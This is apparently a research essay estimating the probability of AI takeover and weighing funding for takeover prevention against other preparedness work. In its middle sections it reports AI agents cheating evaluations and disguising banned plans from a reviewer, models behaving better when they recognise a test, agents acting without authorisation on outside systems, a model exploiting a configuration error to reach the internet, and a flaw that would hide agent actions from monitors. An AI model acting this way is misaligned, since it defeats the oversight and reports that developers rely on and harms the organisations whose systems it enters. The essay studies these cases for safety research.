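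Some much-quoted figures concern far smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes the threshold as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and says the estimates assume no further safeguards. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI that acquires dangerous capabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. A $100 billion loss would be serious, but it would leave nearly all the future's value intact.

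People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders in that field and in AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar views, and that someone who thinks AI is safe is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety.

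An audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an even higher mean estimate, 50.5%, before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this audience and AI researchers partly to self-selection. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to AI Impacts' question, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would try to stop the danger.

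### Estimates from named people

Several researchers estimated the risk from AI in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic drew attention to it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he described as "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

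Other estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of a roughly 50% risk of extinction, with no stated time limit. It also cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

These people are not a representative sample of their profession. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and has acknowledged that safety team members are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Newspapers also have more reason to report a 50% estimate than a 1% one.

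Some middling figures are older and cover AI catastrophe in general, not only takeover. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, spoke in 2023 of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Both figures appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence.

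Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about 35%, used earlier to compare takeover work with preparedness, is for takeover itself. His colleague Buck Shlegeris gives about the same figure for the next ten years alone. Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

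At the top of the range, Greg Colbourn thinks there is about a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligence will wipe out the biosphere this century, unless governments enforce a global moratorium. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid percentages. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, so it does not directly give an overall value of p.

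*MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a forum post by someone outside MIRI, puts its leaders' probability of doom somewhere above 90% and perhaps near 99%. Christiano and Rohin Shah, who have thought about the same arguments for years, are much lower. The post traces the gap to a few disagreements:

- How careless companies will be under competitive pressure. MIRI's leaders expect avoidable mistakes even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.
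- Whether good signs from language models will carry over. These models understand human values fairly well, but later systems may work quite differently.
- What developers have to achieve. Getting an AI to follow instructions and accept correction may be much easier than giving it all of humanity's values.

None of these is about how to calculate risk. The post's author concludes from this confident disagreement that the field probably doesn't understand the core issues yet.

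### Why the figures are not interchangeable

The table shows what some of these estimates measure. It includes a 2022 forecast by Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, as a historical comparison. The newsletter Future Matters reported the forecast at the time.

| Source | Figure | What counts | By when | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | None |
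| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | 2% or 10% (medians) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress |
| Meeting attendees, February 2026 | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction from AI | Ten years | None |
| Williams, September 2026 | 70% | Extinction from AI | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
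| Shlegeris, 2026 | 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | None |
| Colbourn, March 2025 | 90% | Superintelligence wipes out the biosphere | This century | No enforced moratorium |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | Existential catastrophe through AI takeover | 2100 | None |

Samotsvety also gave a figure of 38%, which is easy to confuse with its 25%. The 38% is the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI, assuming someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) by 2070. The group attributed about four-fifths of its overall estimate of AI risk to takeover.

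Assumptions about what people will do matter just as much. If someone puts takeover at 90% without a moratorium, and gives an effective moratorium a 40% chance, their overall p is 54%. Low estimates often rest on an unstated assumption that people will act to reduce the risk. A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low numbers are poor evidence that regulation is unnecessary. Greenblatt's figures range from 7% to 75% depending on how much effort people make, which is wider than the gap between many of the estimates in the table.

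Confusing extinction with takeover can reverse a decision. Suppose someone hears a researcher put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, uses that number as p, the chance of takeover, and puts F, the value of the future if we survive, at 70%. The 30% shortfall in F then looks like the larger problem, since cutting it by a given proportion would add about 3.9 times as much value as cutting p by the same proportion. But if the chance of takeover is above 30%, takeover is the larger problem.

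But Greenblatt guesses that only about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction, even over the following 300 years. If the researcher agrees, and expects AI to cause extinction only through takeover, a 10% chance of extinction implies a 40% chance of takeover. Preventing takeover is then about 1.6 times as large a problem as improving F. With F at 10%, improving F would be the larger problem in both cases, so the mistake matters most for people near the break-even point.

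This correction assumes that losing control destroys nearly all the future's value even if people survive. Some leaders at the February meeting doubted that. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Someone with that view should use the higher p and set T, the value of the future after a takeover, above zero.

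### The Existential Choices Debate Week

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether to prioritize survival or the quality of the future. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) announced a written discussion as part of it. The debate statement was that extra effort does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by improving the future if we survive. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because digital minds might hold most of the future's value.

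Fin Moorhouse pointed out that under this definition a surviving AI would count as intelligent life from Earth, so an AI that killed every human would not have caused "our" extinction. He put the chance of literal extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century. MacAskill suggested asking instead whether we pass a point of no return, for instance if humans and most other mammals die and no technological species evolves again. He put the chance of that at perhaps 1% to 5%.

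Tremlett replied that the definition should probably mention sentience or moral value. He had wanted it to count a world with many unconscious AI systems and no humans as extinction. Colbourn thought AI successors would probably be neither alive nor morally important, so he put extinction at 90%. His figure is more than 90 times Moorhouse's, and a large part of that gap comes from whether AI successors count as survivors. Moorhouse could put takeover at 40% and extinction below 1% without contradiction.

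The debate statement's wording also makes the answers hard to apply to the mootness objection. Under the literal definition, preventing takeover by an AI that survives counts as improving the future. Someone who wanted all available money to go to takeover prevention could therefore disagree with the statement, and so could someone who wanted it all to go to digital minds. Tyler John, a philosopher and one of the invited guests, proposed the better question of whether to focus on ensuring that humans keep final control over AI systems or on ensuring that they do good things with that control.

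The participants also disagreed about which work would have lasting effects. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade unless something soon locks them in. MacAskill thought such a lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

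MacAskill added that people would eventually pay a great deal to survive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. Few people feel anything similar about resources outside the solar system, so he expected work on better futures to stay neglected. Tremlett doubted that a measure used for small policy choices could be applied at this scale.

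These arguments are more useful than a count of votes would be. The participants chose to take part, and they came from a forum whose users take existential risk unusually seriously. Those who agreed with the statement may also have meant different things by "our". Even a lopsided result would not show how AI researchers or the public weigh survival against improving the future.

### How far the estimates can carry a decision

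No forecaster has a track record on AI takeover, because no takeover has happened. Success on shorter-term questions is some evidence of skill, but it hasn't led to agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle 90% of experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who said zero. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines even odds of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis.

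Rough estimates are enough for some purposes. A commenter on Hanania's article argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either is far too high. That seems right for deciding whether to worry, but it's less helpful for dividing a fixed budget. The odds at 17% are about ten times the odds at 2%, and under some assumptions the relative value of takeover work rises by the same factor.

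When comparing the size of the two problems, a precise estimate of p matters only near the break-even point, p = 1 − F. If F is 50% or lower, improving F is the larger problem for every takeover estimate between 5% and 40%. If F is 80%, the break-even point is 20%, which falls inside that range, so the answer depends on which expert's estimate is used. Either way, no probability in this range makes preparedness pointless, because the work keeps at least 60% of the value it would have if takeover were impossible.

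Someone who can't tell which experts are right can weight their estimates. Suppose a donor gives an 80% weight to people who put p at 15% and a 20% weight to people who put it at 99%. The donor's overall p is about 32%, but preparedness work loses only a fifth of the value it had at 15%. If takeover work shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, its value also falls by nearly a fifth, because it achieves little if the pessimists are right. In that case, the donor should split money between the two almost exactly as if p were 15%.

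A campaign against building superintelligence is again the exception. If both estimates assume that someone builds it, each percentage point cut from the chance that it gets built prevents about twice as much takeover risk as it did before the donor gave the pessimists that 20% weight.

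## Evidence on whether takeover risk can be reduced

Nobody has measured a change in p, because researchers can't observe the same future both with and without a safety programme. They can measure how often a particular model misbehaves in a particular test. Concluding that a fix which lowers this rate also lowers p requires assuming several things. The misbehaviour has to be of a kind that could lead to takeover, and the fix has to keep working on far more capable systems. Developers also have to adopt the fix, and it has to be one they would not have found without the extra effort.

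Each assumption can greatly reduce the benefit. Suppose p is 35%, and a fifth of that risk comes from failures that developers can already measure. A method that removes half of that fifth would lower p by 3.5 percentage points if everyone used it. If there is an 80% chance that AI companies would have found an equally good method anyway, funding the research lowers p by only 0.7 points in expectation.

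### Training away known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do some alignment research on their own. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving up a true answer to agree with the user) and covert power-seeking. Each failure was in a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

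Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and its colleagues' results, propose a training method, and train the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

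share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers took the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also barred the agents from training the model to copy a stronger one.

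For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. But the improvement was often far from complete. In a set of runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. Agents that optimised a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

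Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

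The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. But the agents cost far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human. Agents given a human idea to start from did not do clearly better or worse than agents without one, in 30 runs of each.

If these results hold up, they lower p somewhat but also make some human effort less valuable. A donor who pays people to reduce sycophancy on public benchmarks may be funding work that AI companies will soon be able to do almost for free. The donor's money would probably do more good if spent on failures that nobody knows how to score.

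A smaller experiment came closer to the situation people worry about with superintelligence, where a weaker system has to align a stronger one. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

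That is impressive for so little data, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index. The gap between humans and a superintelligence would be much wider. The final score also came from the same kind of audit the agent trained against, so it may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks, so they don't know if they do. If a failure is so new or rare that it has no benchmark, an automated researcher has nothing to optimise. Failures that appear only during days of work would take far longer to study. The paper supports a much lower p only if the failures behind a takeover would show up in advance, in a form that people can score.

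The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported method. In most of the flagged attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in some it disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Their low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence about an AI system that is trying to hide what it does.

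### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study in which they trained models not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue goals that the developers did not intend. The models learned to reason about a set of principles against covert action before doing a task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training.

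If a thirtyfold fall applied to takeover, p would drop from 35% to about 1%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the study found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model treats the situation as real.

The size of this part matters a lot. If the trained model recognises nine tests out of ten and never misbehaves in those, an overall rate of 0.4% implies a rate of 4% in the tests it does not recognise. If the original 13% rate did not depend on whether the model recognised the test, the training would then have cut covert actions in unrecognised tests only about threefold.

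Some alignment researchers call this the King Lear problem, after the king who judges his daughters by how they behave before he hands over his kingdom. One remedy is to build tests in which a model seems to have a real opportunity to do something catastrophic. These tests get harder to build as models get better at noticing small signs that they are being tested. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by rejecting any method that made the model more aware of being tested.

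Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, as the cheating monitor did. But OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, became harder to monitor. If that trend continues, developers will lose one of their better ways to tell whether a model has good aims or is only behaving well for a test.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised. Agents built on OpenAI's models gained improper access to US federal agency websites, an Australian government health statistics portal, and the AI model repository Hugging Face, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. Anthropic found that its own agents had accessed the systems of three organisations during tests that should have been isolated from the real world. The Straits Times'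 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after the Hugging Face incident and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

None of these was an attempt at takeover, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks the Hugging Face incident is a serious warning. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he sees it as the first real event to combine several abilities that researchers had previously seen only separately. He expects future systems with longer-term goals to fail much more ambitiously.

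Newer models do not seem less likely to take unsanctioned actions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra took such actions in a simulated, offline environment more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). It still did so occasionally after testers told it which parts of the environment to work on. The older GPT-5.5 almost never took such actions, though the institute tested it fewer times.

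These comparisons don't separate ability from inclination. A weak model may stay within its limits partly because it can't do much outside them, so the increase doesn't show that Astra has worse goals than its predecessors. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents within bounds, and its safety training still didn't keep up with their abilities. This is modest evidence for a higher p if current efforts continue.

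The incidents' implications for tractability are less clear. If safety work shifts the log-odds of takeover by a fixed amount, someone whose probability of takeover rises from 10% to 20% should expect the same work to reduce that probability by about 1.8 times as much as before. But someone who concludes from the incidents that safety training works badly on capable agents should also expect less from that training, which could cancel the gain.

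The incidents also revealed specific faults for developers and outsiders to repair. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, one of which would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the repairs. The review shows that a small amount of outside work can find serious faults. How much that lowers p depends on whether a more capable agent would find other faults before reviewers did.

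### What the pauses show about slowing development

Another way to lower p is to slow the technology down until safety work can catch up, and a pause in training at OpenAI is evidence about this approach. The company stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

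OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, through previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. The company fixed the faults it found, tightened its network restrictions and cut off the models' internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes useful work that a company under pressure to keep training might have put off.

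Companies also held back finished products. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Veja adds that Anthropic cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April because the model was so good at finding software flaws, then released a more restricted version in June.

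These decisions are evidence that AI companies will sometimes accept a delay for safety. But each delay was short, chosen by a single company, and prompted by a specific problem. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it launched GPT-6.2, and Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public. Neither company showed that it would stay behind a competitor for a year because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

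Advocates of slowing down want far longer delays. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. OpenAI's pause was about 0.3% as long. The plan also depends on a deal that each country can verify, and two companies delaying their own products is very little evidence of whether governments could agree on one.

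The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors. By default, the company would save most of its lead until its systems could automate both AI research and technical safety work, then stop making them more capable. A month of pausing should achieve more then than it would earlier, because AI systems could do much of the safety research and researchers could study the dangerous systems directly.

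On this view, a general pause in 2026 would use up time that might be worth more later. OpenAI's pause was probably an exception, since the company could not safely continue without fixing its security. The roadmap describes takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even if a single careful company follows the plan, and it predicts that companies will behave less reasonably in practice.

Even an international agreement might not lower p by much if it limits only large data centres. One commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement argued that, despite such limits, researchers might publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if the leading companies continue roughly as they have, and thought that regulating their research while letting it continue would barely reduce this.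 Another commenter replied that around 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, limits on computing power would slow that progress too.

The same discussion raised a problem with restricting publication. If the American and Chinese governments both had access to a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. The agreement would then last only if both governments were worried enough about misalignment to refuse to build superintelligence even when they could do so undetected. That would take much more political will than the 2026 pauses required.

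### Whether today's methods will carry over

Pessimists can accept every result above and still think that p will hardly change. Chen and colleagues chose failures with good benchmarks, but nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence would seize power if it could. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check, so AI systems doing it could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if they are not trying to sabotage it.

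The paper distinguishes wrongly believing that a solution works from failing to find one. Researchers who know they have failed can at least warn people not to build the next system. If they wrongly believe they have succeeded, the company will probably go ahead. Suppose safety research cuts the chance that a superintelligence would take over from 50% to 40%, but its apparent success raises the chance that a company builds one from 60% to 80%. The overall probability of takeover then rises from 30% to 32%, even though the research made the system safer.

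Optimists reply that developers don't need a complete theory of alignment if they can catch mistakes in time. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of the first human-level systems make it a top priority to detect misaligned models and correct course, even after deployment.

The events of 2026 give this strategy mixed support. OpenAI caught the problems with GPT-6.1 in its own tests before release, and it contained the September incident. But its agents had already acted without authorisation on other organisations' systems, and an AI capable of taking over might not leave developers time to fix the problem.

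How much such checks could reduce the risk depends on how often training produces misaligned models. Suppose half of newly trained models are misaligned, and a test catches 90% of those and never rejects a good model. A company that keeps retraining until a model passes will end up with a misaligned one about 9% of the time. If 99% of new models are misaligned, that figure rises to about 91%.

In both cases, the test divides the odds of misalignment by ten, which fits the earlier assumption that effort shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. The optimists' strategy is excellent if training often produces aligned models, but nearly useless if it almost never does. The calculation also favors the strategy by assuming that the test will keep its 90% catch rate as AI models become more capable, which pessimists doubt.

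The experiments and incidents so far cannot settle this disagreement, since every system involved was well short of superintelligence, but they make some extreme positions harder to hold. Training clearly changes how models behave outside the tests used to improve them, so alignment work has some value on current systems. Companies with large safety teams and strong incentives still lost control of their agents for a time, so ordinary commercial care is not enough.

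### Guesses at how far the risk could fall

Estimates of how much a serious effort could reduce takeover risk are guesses. Greenblatt, for example, puts the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort. He describes three plans between these extremes. In the first, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In the second, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In the third, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power. He thinks effort should mainly go towards the last two plans, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a lot.

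In another exchange, a researcher guessed that a very well executed programme of fairly ordinary machine-learning research could cut takeover risk from 50% to 5%, dividing the odds by 19. The programme would use huge amounts of work by AI systems when takeover becomes a danger, but it would not need a deep new theory of intelligence.

A critic answered that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the methods in the programme would tend to succeed or fail together. This is a strong objection. If five independent methods each have a 40% chance of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen, only about 8% of the original risk remains, but if all five succeed or fail together, 60% remains. Nobody knows how closely the success of different alignment methods is linked, and experiments on today's models provide little evidence about it.

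Another alignment researcher was less hopeful. In a talk from the early days of ChatGPT, he described a plan in which developers use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and test them in situations that seem to offer a chance to misbehave. In an introduction to the published transcript, he wrote that the talk had been too relaxed about the risks. He also guessed there that if companies used such a plan to deploy transformative AI within ten years, the chance of takeover would still be 10% to 20%. He considered that risk unacceptable and thought people should perhaps aim for about 1% through coordination between companies, better safety arguments and a much slower transition. Reaching 1% would divide the odds of takeover by 11 to 25.

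These guesses come from a small circle of people who discuss the subject with one another, so their rough agreement adds little confidence. The people guessing also start from different assumptions. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions, while the commenter who gave 98% expects measures short of a ban to do almost nothing.

Someone can be somewhat optimistic about reducing takeover risk and still think takeover is very likely. One strategist argued that humanity has more than a 10% chance of avoiding takeover even if the field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, which is consistent with a takeover probability close to 90%. His main point was that survival could depend on luck and on many partial measures, such as imperfect standards and better computer security, so every small improvement helps.

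He also considered several reasons to expect such efforts to fail. AI might improve too quickly, training might naturally produce ambitious goals, or a few misaligned systems might be able to defeat many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely. But if each of these three had an independent 40% chance of being true, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was. His optimism therefore also depends on people being able to survive even if one of these problems turned out to be real.

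None of these guesses shows what another million dollars would achieve. The researcher who imagined a fall from 50% to 5% did not think that spending a billion dollars on today's machine-learning researchers could achieve it. He said that some of the work could start early, but that much of it would become easier once powerful AI systems existed to experiment on, and that it would be hard to verify or expand quickly. The total reduction in risk could therefore be very large even if the next grant buys only a small part of it.

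## Dividing effort between takeover prevention and other preparation

A funder dividing a budget needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve on each problem, and the total at stake is a poor guide to that. Even if takeover is a much larger problem than digital minds, the three-thousandth person to work on takeover might add less than the fiftieth person to work on digital minds.

### How diminishing returns split a budget

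When Forethought compares problems, it assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the resources going to a problem achieves the same amount. Going from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million. If a problem's weight stands for how much good each doubling does, the total is:

total good = takeover weight × log(takeover spending) + preparedness weight × log(preparedness spending)

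The next dollar adds an amount proportional to the problem's weight divided by its current spending. While that figure is higher for one problem than for the other, moving a dollar towards the higher one does more good. At the best split the two figures are equal, so:

takeover spending / preparedness spending = takeover weight / preparedness weight

If returns are logarithmic and all problems are equally tractable, the best split funds each problem in proportion to its size. This gives some support to Ord's Principle of Proportionality, which his critics called unjustified, though logarithmic returns are an assumption.

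Suppose doubling takeover prevention work does three times as much good as doubling preparedness work, and the world currently spends $30 million on takeover prevention and $1 million on preparedness. The good done by the next dollar is then proportional to 3/30 for takeover prevention and 1/1 for preparedness, so it does ten times as much good on preparedness, even though takeover is the more important problem. Doubling the preparedness budget would cost $1 million, while getting the same benefit from takeover prevention would cost about $7.8 million.

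All new money should therefore go to preparedness until its budget reaches $10 million. After that, three-quarters of new money should go to takeover prevention. Without new money, the best split of the existing $31 million would be $23.25 million for takeover prevention and $7.75 million for preparedness, so takeover prevention would lose less than a quarter of its budget. With a weighting of 30:1, the existing split would be right. With 300:1, preparedness should get only about $100,000 of the $31 million.

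The weights depend on p, on F and on how tractable each kind of work is. The table shows the share of the budget that should go to preparedness when F is 50%. In the "fixed fraction" columns, each doubling of spending removes a fixed fraction of p or of F's shortfall. In the "fixed log-odds" columns, each doubling shifts the log-odds of p or F by a fixed amount, treating F as the chance of a great future. In the "10×" columns, doubling spending on takeover prevention removes ten times as large a fraction, or shifts the log-odds ten times as far, as doubling spending on preparedness. All the figures assume that p and F stay roughly constant as money moves between the two kinds of work.

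| p | Fixed fraction, equal tractability | Fixed fraction, 10× | Fixed log-odds, equal tractability | Fixed log-odds, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 47% | 83% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| 75% | 25% | 3% | 40% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% | 34% | 5% |

With F at 50%, equal tractability and a fixed fraction, the preparedness share is 1 − p. Someone who puts p at 75% should therefore want a 3:1 split in favor of takeover prevention, as in the example. To justify a 30:1 split, they would need to think that takeover work is ten times as tractable or that F is much higher. If F is 10%, preparedness should get half the budget when p is 90%, and about 8% when p is 99%.

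Returns may diminish more slowly than they would on a logarithmic curve, and the shape of the curve matters nearly as much as the weights. For example, if the good done grows with the square root of spending, and takeover work does three times as much good as preparedness work at equal budgets, the best split is 9:1. At the existing 30:1, the next dollar would do only about 1.8 times as much good on preparedness as on takeover work.

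If returns don't diminish, the whole budget should go to whichever problem offers more per dollar, as in the model that Elga and colleagues used. Concentrating the budget is also right when work achieves nothing below some level of funding. Suppose a system for verifying a halt to AI development costs $30 million, and half a system detects nothing. A funder with $31 million should pay for all of it or none of it, because a 3:1 split in its favor would waste more than $23 million. A space treaty may have such a threshold, and so may Colbourn's moratorium, since a halt that one major country ignores could be worth very little.

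Preparedness should also get nothing if nobody can find tractable preparedness work, because its weight is then zero. The logarithm can obscure how close a problem is to this case, because its slope is infinite at zero spending. The formula therefore gives some money to every problem with a positive weight, however small, even though the first dollars spent on a real problem have only finite value.

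### Where the money and people are

Takeover prevention gets far more funding than other preparedness work, and the gap is probably growing. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads.

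Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough, partly because some funders give to others on the list, so some money is counted twice. The 2026 figure also includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published a list of those grants. Neither total includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

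Some of the money is for work other than takeover prevention. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, lists AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems as its interests within AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include AI's impact on young people.

Estimates of the number of people vary more. One count of organisations in 2025 found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in AI safety, about 600 of them in technical work. This was probably too low, since it relied partly on guesses from staff pages, and the person who made it had repeatedly revised earlier years' figures upward in later counts. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" work on misalignment.

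Staffing and funding figures for preparedness work exist only for parts of the field. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, guesses that fewer than 50 people work full-time on digital minds and that funding is in the low millions. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* estimates that a few dozen people work on extreme, AI-driven concentration of power, not all of them full-time. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on the subject, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

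| Area | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, from Manifund's rows | 1,100 to a few thousand |
| Digital minds | Low millions (Birnbaum) | Fewer than 50 full-time (Birnbaum) |
| Extreme power concentration | One public programme of $4 million, plus private money (80,000 Hours) | A few dozen (80,000 Hours) |

These figures are roughly consistent with Forethought's guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, after accounting for the quality of money and labour. If private grants and smaller areas brought preparedness funding to $10–20 million in 2025, AI safety received about 30 to 60 times as much. If about 100 people work on preparedness, about 11 to 30 times as many work on AI safety. The 30:1 split in the earlier example is therefore close to the real one.

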